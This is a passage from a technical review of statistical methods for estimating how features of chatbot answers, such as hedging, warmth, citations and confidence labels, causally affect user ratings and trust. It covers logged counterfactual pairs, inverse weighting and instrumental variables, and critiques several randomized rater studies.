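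In simulations with three language models and a true effect of 5, adjusting for the full embedding missed most of the effect. For features that responded reasonably well to steering, its average error was 3.9 to 4.3, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 for residualization and 1.0 to 1.2 for dropping the first component. For features that responded poorly, residualization occasionally failed badly, with an average error of 379 for one model, while dropping the first component stayed accurate to within about 1.1.

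The simulations favor the method, however, because the researchers generated the ratings from the residualized embeddings. The feature takes only two values, so the prediction of $x_j$ from it is just each group's average, and subtracting that prediction gives both groups the same average. This removes any systematic difference between the groups from the summary, along with the feature, so the simulated ratings could hardly depend on such a difference. A plain difference in averages should also have done well on most of these data, but the reported comparison is with the full embedding.

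Real side effects are systematic differences. If hedged responses are 20 words longer on average, residualization removes those 20 words from the measure of length, and the analysis then attributes raters' dislike of the extra words to hedging. Here $L$ is 0.005 points per word and $\delta$ is 20 words, so $L\delta$ is 0.10, which equals the direct effect that the adjustment was supposed to remove. Feldman and colleagues have a good remedy for summaries that reveal too much, but their simulations don't show whether it corrects for side effects at all. Testing this would require ratings, preferably from people, that depend on the original texts.

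## Using randomness that deployed systems already produce

A chatbot that gets the same question twice will usually give two different answers. One may hedge while the other doesn't, and chance determines which one the user sees. Ordinary chatbot use therefore contains a huge number of tiny experiments. In their July 2026 paper, Athey and colleagues work out how to analyze them. Nobody has to write an instruction or recruit raters, but the company has to record an answer that the user could have seen but didn't, which it would normally discard or never generate. The researchers call these records logged counterfactual exposures.

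### From sampled answers to an estimate

The basic method has five steps:

1. For each rated answer, log a second answer that the system could have shown the same user at the same point, along with each answer's chance of being the one shown.
2. Score both answers for the feature, such as whether they hedge.
3. Keep only the pairs in which one answer has the feature and the other doesn't.
4. Weight each rating by the inverse of the chance that the user would see that answer and not the other one.
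5. Subtract the average rating of the shown answers without the feature from the average for those with it.

Suppose a company logs 10,000 rated answers, each with one unshown answer that had an equal chance of being shown. Half the questions are hard. The model hedges in 80% of its answers to hard questions and 20% of its answers to easy ones. Unhedged answers have an average rating of 5.0 on hard questions and 7.0 on easy ones, and hedging lowers the rating by 0.6 points on both. The analyst sees only the pairs of answers and the ratings.

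| Shown answer | Unshown answer | Pairs | Mean rating | Hard questions (unknown to the analyst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | Hedged | 3,400 | 4.52 | 94% |
| Hedged | Not hedged | 1,600 | 5.40 | 50% |
| Not hedged | Hedged | 1,600 | 6.00 | 50% |
| Not hedged | Not hedged | 3,400 | 6.88 | 6% |

Comparing all the hedged answers with all the others gives 4.8 − 6.6 = −1.8, three times the true penalty. Using only the pairs that differ gives 5.4 − 6.0 = −0.6, the true penalty. In those pairs either answer could have reached the user, so hard questions are equally common whether the user saw the hedged answer or the other one. Everything else settled before the system picked an answer, including the user's mood and generosity, is balanced in the same way, and the analyst doesn't have to measure any of it. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is about 0.07.

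### Why tied pairs have to go

In a tied pair, the user would have seen a hedge either way (or no hedge either way), so the pair contains no information about hedging. Keeping tied pairs distorts the estimate in a way that depends on how the analyst uses them. Comparing the two kinds of tied pairs gives 4.52 − 6.88 = −2.4, because one group consists almost entirely of hard questions and the other of easy ones. Entering the ties as zeros dilutes the estimate to $(1 - 0.68) \times (-0.6) = -0.19$. Athey and colleagues also consider a weighting that treats every tied pair as if the user had seen the answer with less of the feature, which would give an estimate of −7.9 on a 10-point scale in the example.

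Dropping ties, unlike dropping responses that failed to hedge, preserves the randomization, because whether two answers differ doesn't depend on which one the user saw.

The method wastes data, since 68% of the ratings in the example go unused. Logging several unshown answers reduces this waste because each forms its own pair with the shown answer, so a rating is useful if any of them differs from the shown one. Pairs that share a rating are not independent, and the standard errors have to account for this.

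Voluntary ratings are a more serious problem. If hedged answers annoy people into clicking the rating button, the two groups of ratings come from different kinds of users, even though the system chose the answers at random. Counting the rated pairs in the log is a partial check. If both answers in a pair were equally likely to be shown, the hedged one should have been shown in about half of the rated pairs where only one answer is hedged. A split of 1,900 to 1,300 would mean that the answer affected who rated it.

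### Unequal and unknown probabilities

If the company samples the second answer from the same model, with the same prompt and settings, each answer automatically had a 50% chance of being the one shown, because the two could just as well have come in the opposite order. This is true even if the model is a thousand times more likely to produce one text than the other.

They are not equal when the system drafts two answers and a ranking step picks one. Suppose it picks the hedged draft 75% of the time on hard questions and 25% of the time on easy ones. Among pairs that differ, half of them on hard questions, the hedged answers that users see would average 4.9 and the unhedged ones 6.5. The gap of −1.6 is mostly confounding again. If $p_i$ is the chance that the system shows the hedged answer in pair $i$, and $V_i$ is 1 if it did so, the corrected estimate is

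$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{V_i\,Y_i}{p_i} - \frac{(1-V_i)\,Y_i}{1-p_i}\right].$$

A hedged answer to an easy question had a one-in-four chance of being shown to the user, so it counts four times. With this weighting, the averages return to 5.4 and 6.0, and the estimate returns to −0.6. If the ranking step always shows the higher-scoring draft, there is no randomized experiment, because the other draft has no chance of being shown.

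Production systems rarely record $p_i$, but a company can often estimate it by running the system again. If the system has a ranking step, the company can repeat the choice between the same two drafts. If it is a plain chatbot, the company can resend the prompt. The share of reruns that give a hedged answer then replaces $p_i$ in the formula, which the analyst applies to every rated answer whose prompt produces both hedged and unhedged answers.

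Combining the two approaches can easily produce a wrong estimate. Athey and colleagues describe the weights as applying to pairs that differ, which is right if the system had settled on two candidates before choosing between them, but wrong if the pair is just two samples from a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot hedges in 80% of its answers to a prompt, and every answer would get a 5, so hedging has no effect. Among pairs of samples that differ, the user saw the hedged one half the time, so weighting by the 80% and 20% shares gives $\tfrac12(5/0.8) - \tfrac12(5/0.2) = -9.4$ instead of zero. An analyst should either keep only the pairs that differ and weight them equally, or keep all the answers and weight them by the shares. The two estimates can differ somewhat if the effect of hedging varies across prompts, because the paired version gives more weight to prompts where the model hedges about half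 the time.

Estimating the share introduces another error, because the formula divides by the share. If the true share is 20%, the weight should be 5. But if half of the researcher's estimates are 10% and half are 30%, the average weight is 6.7. Athey and colleagues avoid this error with inverse sampling, a method from the 1940s. The researcher reruns the prompt until the kind of answer the user saw has come up $r$ times, and counts the total number of reruns, $T$. The average of $T/r$ is exactly the right weight, even for small $r$. With $r = 5$, the noise in the weights adds at most about 10% to the standard error. This takes ten reruns per rated answer on average, because users seldom see the kinds of answers that take many reruns to reproduce.

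Extreme shares remain a problem even when the weights are exactly right. If a model hedges on a prompt only 1% of the time, each user who sees a hedge counts 100 times, and a few such users can dominate the estimate. Athey and colleagues therefore drop prompts whose share is too close to 0% or 100%, for example below 10% or above 90%. This changes the question slightly, because the estimate no longer covers prompts on which the model nearly always does the same thing.

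The decision to drop a prompt must not depend on which answer the user saw. A limit on reruns can accidentally break this rule, because a prompt is most likely to reach the limit when the user saw the rare kind of answer. The researchers suggest choosing the trimming range to match the limit, so that prompts likely to reach it are already excluded.

Rerunning also requires the system to be the same as when the user saw the answer, including the model version, prompt and sampling settings. The researchers propose checking this by comparing the reruns with the answers users received. Among prompts where 30% of the reruns hedge, about 30% of users should have received a hedged answer. If 45% did, something has changed. Companies should also store the full text of the unshown answers, in case they later want to study a feature they hadn't thought to score.

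### What the estimate includes

The estimate of −0.6 is the effect of showing one of this system's hedged answers instead of an unhedged one. When the model hedges, it may also write more, explain its reasoning or get the answer wrong, and the estimate includes the effects of those differences. A company can use it to predict how ratings would change if it showed the hedged draft whenever the two drafts differed.

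In the linear model that Athey and colleagues use as an illustration, the bundled effect per unit of feature $c$ is

$$\theta = \beta_c + \beta_s\,\frac{E[\Delta_s]}{E[\Delta_c]},$$

where $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ are the isolated effects of $c$ and of another feature $s$, and $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_s$ are the differences between the two answers in a pair, always subtracting the answer with less of $c$. If hedged answers are 20 words longer than their partners and 100 extra words cost half a point, then $-0.10$ of the $-0.60$ comes from length and the isolated effect is $-0.50$. The two effects are equal only if the other features that raters care about are the same on average in both answers, or if their contributions happen to cancel. (The formula also assumes that everyone reacts to the feature in the same way.)

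With enough data, the analyst can get closer to the effect of hedging alone by keeping only pairs of nearly equal length. This is valid because the absolute difference in length doesn't depend on which answer the user saw. Selecting pairs by the length of the shown answer would be invalid. If the model's hedged answers are always much longer, no pairs of nearly equal length exist, and more logs can't separate hedging from length. The estimate also still includes the effects of any unmeasured features that vary with hedging.

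Researchers who want to isolate the effect of a single feature usually have to construct their own pairs. *Smiles in Profiles* (2022) did this for photographs on a lending site, using an image generator to make portraits that differ only in one feature, such as a smile. Tools that rewrite text cannot yet change a single feature as precisely.

Comparisons between groups of users can also mislead. Suppose raters value an extra 100 words less when an answer is already long, and the chatbot writes longer answers for people who like detail. The effect of length will then look smaller for those people, even if everyone values length in the same way, because the answers in their pairs are already longer. Athey and colleagues recommend holding the average length of each pair fixed when comparing groups.

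### Why ordinary regressions drift

The researchers compare their method with ordinary regressions in an example about loans. A site shows each person a pitch for a borrower, and the person recommends approving the loan or not. A recommender first selects the two pitches that best match the person's tastes, so people who like concrete pitches tend to get two concrete ones. It then shows one of the two at random. As the sample grows, the estimated effects of concreteness approach

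$$\text{naive: } \theta + \eta b + \psi c, \qquad \text{adjusted: } \theta + \psi c', \qquad \text{within pairs: } \theta.$$

Here $\eta$ is how much a taste that the analyst can observe affects approval, and $\psi$ is how much a trait that the analyst can't observe affects it. The slopes $b$ and $c$ measure how much stronger the taste and the trait are among people who saw a pitch one unit more concrete, and $c'$ is the slope for the trait after adjusting for the taste. If $\eta$ is 10 percentage points and $b$ is 0.5, the naive regression overstates the effect of concreteness by 5 points.

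When the recommender sorts people more strongly by their observed taste, the naive estimate becomes less accurate, while the adjusted estimate doesn't change. When it sorts them by the unobserved trait, the adjusted estimate becomes less accurate too. The within-pair estimate stays the same in both cases because both pitches in a pair were meant for the same person. These results come from algebra, so they show what happens when the method's assumptions hold but aren't evidence that real logs satisfy them.

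We can also use the unshown answer to check whether an ordinary regression is confounded. Users never saw this answer, so it works as a placebo, and any effect it appears to have on ratings must come from something else. In the hedging logs, regressing ratings on whether each of the two answers hedges gives a coefficient of −1.48 for the shown answer and −0.88 for the unshown one. Hedging that no user saw appears to lower ratings by almost a point because the model tends to hedge in both answers when the question is hard.

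Adding question difficulty to this regression would bring the placebo coefficient to zero, but it wouldn't if the cause were an unrecorded user trait or another feature of the shown answer that is correlated with hedging in the unshown one. A clearly nonzero coefficient is a reason to distrust the regression but not the within-pair estimate, which is designed to handle this kind of selection. When the two answers had equal chances of being shown, subtracting one coefficient from the other gives the within-pair estimate: $-1.48 + 0.88 = -0.60$.

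Some platforms record only approval, such as a thumbs-up. Athey and colleagues warn that comparing liked answers with the unshown alternatives is biased even if the system picks answers at random, because it selects on the outcome. The comparison can still give the ratio of approval rates. Suppose that among pairs where only one answer is hedged, 20% of users like the hedged answer when they see it and 30% like the unhedged one. If both are equally likely to be shown, 40% of the liked answers will be hedged. The analyst can infer the two-to-three ratio from that share, but needs a log that includes answers without a thumbs-up to learn that hedging lowers approval by 10 percentage points. Using answers to other people's prompts as the comparison is worse, since it mostly reflects differences in what the system writes for different users.

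### Comparing models with single ratings

Asking people to choose between two responses is awkward when the responses are long, and more so when each is a whole conversation. Athey and colleagues suggest sending each prompt to two models, showing the user one of the responses at random and asking them to rate it. The log contains that rating and the features of both responses.

A company can work out which model people prefer without the unshown response, because chance decided which model each person rated. The unshown response is useful for studying how a feature, such as hedging, affects ratings. The company could take the pairs in which only one response hedged and compare ratings from users who saw that response with ratings from users who saw the other. But responses from different models also tend to differ in other ways. If model A hedges more and is also more accurate, the company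 will attribute some of the effect of A's accuracy to hedging, so two samples from the same model are better for studying a feature.

Having each person rate one response also requires more people than having each person rate both. If a person's two ratings have correlation $\rho$, single ratings take $2/(1-\rho)$ times as many people for the same precision. At $\rho = 0.5$ that is four times as many, though each person reads half as much.

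### Experiments as instruments

Companies also regularly run deliberate experiments on their products, and researchers have reused these as instruments for over a decade. The classic application is to search advertising. Ads at the top of the page get more clicks, but they are there partly because they are better ads. *Experiments as Instruments* (Goldman and Rao, 2015) used a search engine's internal experiments, which moved ads up and down for unrelated reasons, to estimate the effect of position itself. The effect differed by up to 100% across types of ads. When someone searched for a brand, for instance, a good position was worth much more to the brand's competitors than to the brand.

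Hartford, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Deep IV*, developed a version of the method that uses neural networks, so that the effect can be curved and can vary with the context. One network learns $F(d \mid x, z)$, the distribution of the feature $d$ in context $x$ under experiment $z$. A second network learns the function $h$ that best satisfies

$$E[Y \mid x, z] = \int h(d, x)\, dF(d \mid x, z),$$

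meaning that its predictions, averaged over the values of the feature that the experiment produces, match the average outcome. In a talk on the method, Taddy, Lewis and colleagues (2016), in *Counterfactuals via Deep IV*, applied it to Goldman and Rao's data, with 74 million click rates for 10,000 search terms and about 100 background experiments as the instrument.

Hartford, Lewis and colleagues (2016) observe in an earlier version of the paper that the second network is pushed toward an effect of zero in any context where the experiments don't change the feature. This weakness of flexible models would be easy to miss in a study of ratings. If no experiment changed hedging in medical answers, the network could estimate that hedging has no effect on how people rate those answers, even though the data contain no evidence either way.

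For chatbots, the obvious instrument is a new system prompt that only some users receive, such as the one that promotes friendliness. This needs less data than logged pairs do, because the log only needs to record which version each user had, the answers they saw and their ratings. In the simplest case, two-stage least squares needs only group averages, which Peysakhovich and Eckles point out most companies' testing systems already store.

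But the instrument must satisfy the exclusion restriction, which means it can affect ratings only through the feature being studied. Peysakhovich and Eckles mention the term "fat hand" for interventions that change many things at once, as most product experiments do. Even a one-line change to the system prompt can violate the restriction.

Choosing the experiment carefully can make exclusion more plausible. Friedberg, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments*, wanted to measure the effect of an ad's position in LinkedIn's feed. Most experiments that move ads do it by changing the predictions of what users will like, which could affect clicks in other ways. They chose an experiment on how advertisers bid, which moved ads without changing those predictions. An equally clean experiment for the tone of an answer is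 hard to think of, because the same model produces both the tone and the content.

Their results also show how badly monotonicity can fail. Among the 30 ad campaigns with the most views, the experiment significantly raised the position of 47% and lowered that of 10%. Friedberg and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each campaign, which avoids mixing campaigns that moved in opposite directions but can't rule out opposite movements within a campaign. A prompt that promotes friendliness could likewise make some replies less friendly, for example by adding forced cheer to an answer about a bereavement. A researcher who suspects this can estimate a range instead of a single number. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) derives bounds on a new policy's effect without assuming monotonicity, and finds that for an important class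 of policies the assumption wouldn't narrow the bounds.

| | Logged pairs | Experiment or system prompt as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Source of randomness | Which answer the system showed | Which version the user got |
| Data needed | Rating, features of shown and unshown answers, chance of each | Rating, feature of the shown answer, version |
| Main assumptions | The unshown answer could have been shown, and its chance is correct | The version affects ratings only through the feature and never moves it the wrong way |
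| Cases the estimate covers | Prompts where the system varies by itself | Replies that the version changes |

Both methods estimate the effect of a bundle, but not necessarily the same one. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, analyze instruments for treatments that consist of several components, such as years of education or calories. If component $j$ has effect $\beta_j$ on the outcome and weight $\alpha_j$ in the overall measure, and the instrument changes it by $\delta_j$, then the instrumental-variable estimate approaches

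$$\frac{\sum_j \beta_j\,\delta_j}{\sum_j \alpha_j\,\delta_j}.$$

Suppose a friendliness score is the sum of an enthusiasm score, which lowers ratings by 0.2 per unit, and a personal attention score, which raises them by 0.4 per unit. A new system prompt adds 0.8 units of enthusiasm and 0.2 of attention, so using the prompt as an instrument gives an effect of $-0.16 + 0.08 = -0.08$ per unit of friendliness. When the model is one unit friendlier by chance, the difference is 0.3 units of enthusiasm and 0.7 of attention, so the logged pairs give $-0.06 + 0.28 = +0.22$. The company would conclude from the prompt change that users dislike friendliness and from the logged pairs that they like it. Both estimates would be correct, because each measures the effect of a different mix of enthusiasm and attention.

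Tsao and colleagues find that the instrument correctly estimates the effect of a planned change only if every component has the same effect per unit of the overall score, or if the planned change alters the components in the same proportions as the instrument did. They consider the second condition highly contrived for most policies. It is less contrived for a company that plans to adopt the prompt it tested, but that company doesn't need an instrument. For a company that plans to generate two drafts and show the friendlier one, the logged pairs are the better guide.

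## What randomized studies of raters have found

Several research groups have changed AI responses and measured how people's judgments changed. Most only compare average judgments between conditions. Some of these comparisons measure the effect of an instruction to the model, others the effect of an exact edit or of many changes at once. Readers usually have to work out which from the study design.

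### Assertive and complex language

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), an early study, comes closest to an encouragement design. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with tone varied by an instruction that raters never saw. The instruction told the model to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use short, simple words, or to use long words and technical terms. A fifth set of responses was written without any such instruction. Crowdworkers made 7,200 annotations of 1,500 responses, including quality checks. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third scored assertiveness and complexity. Using separate groups prevented one person's general liking for a response from raising both its quality and assertiveness scores.

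The instructions changed the perceived tone as intended. The assertive and complex versions got slightly higher quality scores, and the cautious version got the lowest. The effect on fact-checking was larger. The researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves and compared their findings with what the crowdworkers had flagged.

| Instruction to the model | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
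|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors in the authoritative responses about twice as often as in the cautious ones, yet crowdworkers flagged errors in the authoritative responses less than a third as often. These differences are effects of the instruction, so they include the effects of everything else it changed. The most obvious side effect was the increase in real errors, which should have led crowdworkers to flag more errors, not fewer. The researchers' count is less certain because it covers roughly 50 to 60 responses per instruction, so the 12-point difference in error rates between authoritative and cautious responses has a standard error of about 7 points.

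Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality, and they point out that it is hard to tell which causes which. Using their instructions as instruments for perceived assertiveness could help answer this, and the data are public.

The main obstacle is refusals. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and in another part of the paper refusal was the error most strongly associated with low quality scores, so keeping the refusals would violate the exclusion restriction. Dropping them, as the researchers did for their main results, removes far more prompts from one condition than from the other. Comparing the authoritative version with the uninstructed one would avoid most of this problem if the authoritative instruction caused few extra refusals. The estimate would still need to correct for complexity, because raters also judged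 simpler language to be less assertive, but the two complexity instructions could serve as the second instrument.

Another experiment in the paper left the responses unchanged but sometimes paired them with prompts they did not answer. Crowdworkers correctly marked these responses down for irrelevance. They also flagged more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt and they had been told to judge facts in absolute terms. Raters who see one flaw in a response apparently judge it more harshly in other ways too, so their error flags partly measure overall approval.

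### Citations that few people check

Citations are easier to randomize than tone because a researcher can add them without changing the answer. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) randomized citations and other features in a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, on topics such as gun control and adult vaccination. The researchers varied whether the answers came with reference links, highlighting of uncertain passages, an explanation of how AI search works, or the share of users who had found the answer helpful. Some participants saw the same text presented as an ordinary search result. Participants reported their trust by agreeing or disagreeing with five statements, for example that the response was accurate or complete.

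Reference links significantly raised trust, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. People trusted identical text less when they believed AI had produced it. A high helpfulness figure (between 65% and 95%) increased trust, and a low one (5% to 35%) reduced it. Each edit changed only the intended feature of the display, so the difference in average trust is the effect of that edit. Because the researchers drew the helpfulness figure at random within each range, they could also use their data to estimate how much trust changes with each additional ten points.

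Highlighting lowered trust, and Li and Aral conclude that this happens whether the system's confidence is high or low. Their design supports a narrower conclusion, because no version highlighted only high-confidence passages. One version marked low-confidence passages in orange, and the other also marked high-confidence passages in green, so the orange could be responsible for both results.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which 303 people each typed ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Each person was randomly assigned to see answers with no citations, one or five for the whole session. The citations were either search results for the answer or links taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations significantly more, but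 they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

The evidence for this is weaker than the reported test suggests. The F statistic of 10.2 for the number of citations was calculated as if about 3,000 ratings were independent, although each person gave ten. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$ times as large, and F falls to about 2.8, slightly too low to be significant at the 5% level. Answers with citations also took a little longer to appear because the site had to run a search first, though this is probably a minor side effect.

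The comparison of relevant with random links is an encouragement design, although the researchers do not analyze it as one. On the page, a citation was just a number in brackets, and the web address appeared only when the participant moved the mouse over it. Participants did this for 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10%. For the other 90%, the relevant and random versions looked exactly the same. Whether the links were relevant could therefore affect trust only through someone looking, which is the exclusion restriction in an unusually convincing form. Among answers whose links people checked, the effect of finding an irrelevant one is

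$$\frac{\text{difference in average trust between relevant and random links}}{\text{share of answers checked}} \approx \frac{\text{difference}}{0.10},$$

assuming that people checked about as often in both groups.

Ding and colleagues report that random links significantly lowered trust. Even a difference of 0.2 points between the groups would then mean that finding an irrelevant link lowers trust by about 2 points. This is possible, but finding a bad link may also lower a participant's trust in later answers. About 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least once. Dividing the 0.2 points by this share instead would give a loss of about 0.5 points for a person who ever checks, averaged over all ten answers. The difference may also be partly noise, for the same reason that the F statistic is too large.

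The low rate of checking also helps explain why the broken and invented links in the larger experiment did no harm. Many participants may have reacted to seeing a link without checking where it led.

### Confidence labels

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested labels indicating how reliable an answer is. They showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot exchange about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong at random. Below it, some participants saw a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent bubble with the same information, or icons for sources. Others saw source icons and a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, and a control group saw only the answer.

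Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 before learning whether it was right. Among the roughly 4,100 people who saw some indication of confidence, the average rating was 3.77 when the indicated confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and incorrect ones 3.62. Labeling an answer as high rather than low confidence therefore raised its rating by 0.15 points, the same as the difference between correct and incorrect answers, and helped wrong answers about as much as right ones. The label's effect is small, about 0.16 standard deviations, but the large sample makes the estimate precise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.20 points.

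For the labels, percentages and bubbles, this is the effect of an exact edit. The sentences about confidence are a bundle of changes because they also add content. For instance, the low-confidence version of the gardening answer advises the reader to check another source. An instrumental estimate would be useful for finding the effect of the confidence that a participant noticed. If only half of the participants had noticed the indicator and it did nothing to the others, the effect among those who noticed would double to 0.30. The study's main measures cover accuracy, trust, overall impressions and intentions to use the chatbot, but not whether participants had seen the indicator.

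The type of indicator mattered less than its content. Participants trusted the chatbot somewhat more with a text label or source icons than with a percentage, but ratings often did not differ from those of the control group. These ratings average over high- and low-confidence indicators, which had opposite effects, so the similarity to the control group should not count as evidence that people ignored the indicators. Perceived accuracy was highest on average with source icons (3.79), but no pair of indicators differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

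The researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct. On a five-point scale, trust rose by 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one, and differences between types of indicator disappeared. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell more for people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than for those who had seen low confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues relate this to people judging confident mistakes harshly. But part of the difference could arise because the high-confidence label had raised initial impressions, so trust had further to fall even if everyone ended up at the same level. The difference also depended on whether the answer was wrong, which gives their interpretation some support, though this interaction was small.

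### Warmth

Making a response warmer requires rewriting it, which can change several features at once. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had a chatbot write neutral answers and then rewrite them in a warm style, with emojis, the opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions along with the chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong, and let them search the web. Participants rated the warm chatbot at 5.66 for warmth on a seven-point scale and the neutral one at 4.78. The warm style included praise and enthusiasm as well as a friendly tone, so the difference between the two chatbots is the combined effect of these features.

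When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often, by 0.72 logits (standard error 0.33). That would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to about 67%. The estimate for correct answers was nearly the same, at 0.66 (standard error 0.35), though it just missed significance. The researchers present the first result as a risk of overreliance, but the results fit a general increase in agreement at least as well as an effect specific to wrong answers.

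The analysis makes the size of the effect hard to interpret. The researchers controlled for how difficult participants thought each question was for the chatbot, how confident they were in their own answers and how much they trusted chatbots, all measured after participants had seen the chatbot's answers. If warmth makes a chatbot seem more capable, controlling for perceived difficulty removes part of the effect of warmth. The researchers also excluded people who had agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished within five minutes, so the outcome partly determined who was in the sample. An instrumental estimate would require dividing the difference in unadjusted agreement rates between the two groups by the 0.88-point difference in perceived warmth. Dividing the logit coefficient instead would not give an average effect.

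The same three researchers also randomized warmth in a second experiment with a different outcome. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for flood risks. Each participant then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant was randomly assigned to be either neutral or warm (with greetings, praise and emojis). It was also randomly assigned to be either general or tailored, and the tailored version explained its points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The underlying arguments were identical in all four conditions. The outcome was the drop in the participant's confidence in the experts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

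| Assistant | Perceived warmth (1–7) | Words per answer | Reading ease | Fall in confidence in experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, general | 4.24 | 97.5 | 26.4 | 11.5 |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.73 | 118.5 | 39.6 | 4.4 |
| Warm, general | 5.37 | 97.6 | 33.9 | 4.0 |
| Warm, tailored | 5.46 | 118.8 | 44.3 | 8.2 |

The assistant with neither warmth nor tailoring was the most persuasive. Adding either one alone made it less persuasive, but adding both made it about as persuasive as the plain version, with the difference within sampling error.

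The table also shows that tailoring added 21 words to each answer and that both changes made the text easier to read (a higher score means easier text). Tailoring also raised perceived warmth by half a point when the tone was neutral. When the researchers added length and readability to their statistical model, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant. They acknowledge that this does not show that length and readability were responsible, because the random changes had caused both. Length alone can't explain the pattern, because tailoring added the same number of words whether the tone was warm or neutral but reduced persuasion only when it was neutral.

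### An instrumental estimate from published numbers

These averages are enough to compute an instrumental-variable estimate that the paper does not report. The feature is perceived warmth, the instrument is the random assignment to a warm or neutral assistant, and the outcome is the fall in confidence. For the general assistants,

$$\hat\beta = \frac{3.99 - 11.47}{5.37 - 4.24} = \frac{-7.48}{1.13} \approx -6.6.$$

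Each additional point of perceived warmth would thus have made the assistant 6.6 points less persuasive. The instrument is strong by most standards, with an F statistic of about 41. The Anderson–Rubin interval runs from −13.8 to −0.8, if perceived warmth and the fall in confidence are uncorrelated within each condition. (The published averages and standard deviations do not reveal that correlation, and a different value would change the interval.)

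Random assignment is the easiest assumption to accept. The researchers dropped only 22 of 429 people, and the four groups were similar in age, sex and initial confidence. Monotonicity requires that no participant found the warm assistant colder than they would have found the neutral one. This is probably true of most people, although some may see praise and emojis from a machine as insincere. A researcher with the full distribution of warmth ratings could look for signs of a violation.

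The exclusion assumption is much harder to defend. It requires that the warm assistant affected confidence only by seeming warm, but the assistant also praised the user, used emojis and wrote more readable text. The researchers suggest that the emojis may have made it seem less competent, in which case the estimate attributes the effect of seeming less competent to warmth. Participants also rated warmth after they had revised their opinion, so those whom the assistant had persuaded may have remembered it as friendlier. The denominator would then partly measure the outcome.

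The other half of the experiment allows a check. Among the tailored assistants, the same calculation gives

$$\hat\beta = \frac{8.23 - 4.41}{5.46 - 4.73} = \frac{3.82}{0.73} \approx +5.2,$$

so warmth appears to make the assistant more persuasive. This second estimate is imprecise, with a usual 95% interval of about −3.7 to 14.1. But the two estimates differ by more than sampling error would easily explain. The overidentification statistic, computed from the two rating differences and first stages, is 4.8, and the 5% threshold is 3.84. No single effect of perceived warmth fits both halves of the data well.

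Warmth itself may help a tailored message and hurt a general one, perhaps because personal references seem odd in a neutral tone. Alternatively, the warm instruction may have had different side effects in the two settings. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right. Pooling the two halves gives −2.0 points per point of warmth, with an interval from about −7 to 3, but this average describes neither setting. Testing several warm instructions, only some of them with praise or emojis, would be more informative.

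Even under ideal assumptions, the estimate would measure persuasion. Participants never rated the quality of the answers. A lower number might mean they disliked the warm assistant or paid less attention to its arguments.

### Ratings from people at work

The participants in those experiments had little at stake. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, instead collected ratings from people using OpenHands, an open-source software agent, for their own programming. Their data cover more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users. The platform randomly chose a version of the agent for each new conversation and invited the user to rate the agent from one to five stars after each piece of work.

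The choice of language model affected user satisfaction the most. Users were about 6% more satisfied with Claude Sonnet 4 than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 8% less satisfied with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. Showing users a plan of the work raised satisfaction by about 3%. Summarizing old parts of the conversation sooner, to save money, had no clear effect on satisfaction.

Each comparison gives the effect of a whole design, which the platform needs to choose between designs. The choice of model would be a poor instrument for any single feature, but the planning experiment is more promising. The agent wrote a plan only for tasks it classified as complex, so the experiment randomized encouragement to plan, and the logs should show which conversations contained a plan. Dividing the difference in ratings by the share of conversations with a plan would give the effect in those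 conversations. This estimate would combine the effect of seeing a plan with the effect of the agent following one. The second effect may be large, because the agent without plans was 12.8% more likely to misunderstand the user.

Only about 5% of interactions received a rating. To use the rest, the researchers trained a model to predict satisfaction from features such as the user's mood and whether the agent had saved its code. For each version of the agent, they then estimated average satisfaction as

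$$\hat\mu = \bar Y_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_{\text{unrated}} - \bar f_{\text{rated}}\big),$$

where $f$ is the predicted rating and $\lambda$ controls how much weight the predictions get. If the unrated sessions look less satisfying than the rated ones, the formula lowers the average. Even a poor prediction model introduces no bias, as long as the rated and unrated sessions come from the same distribution.

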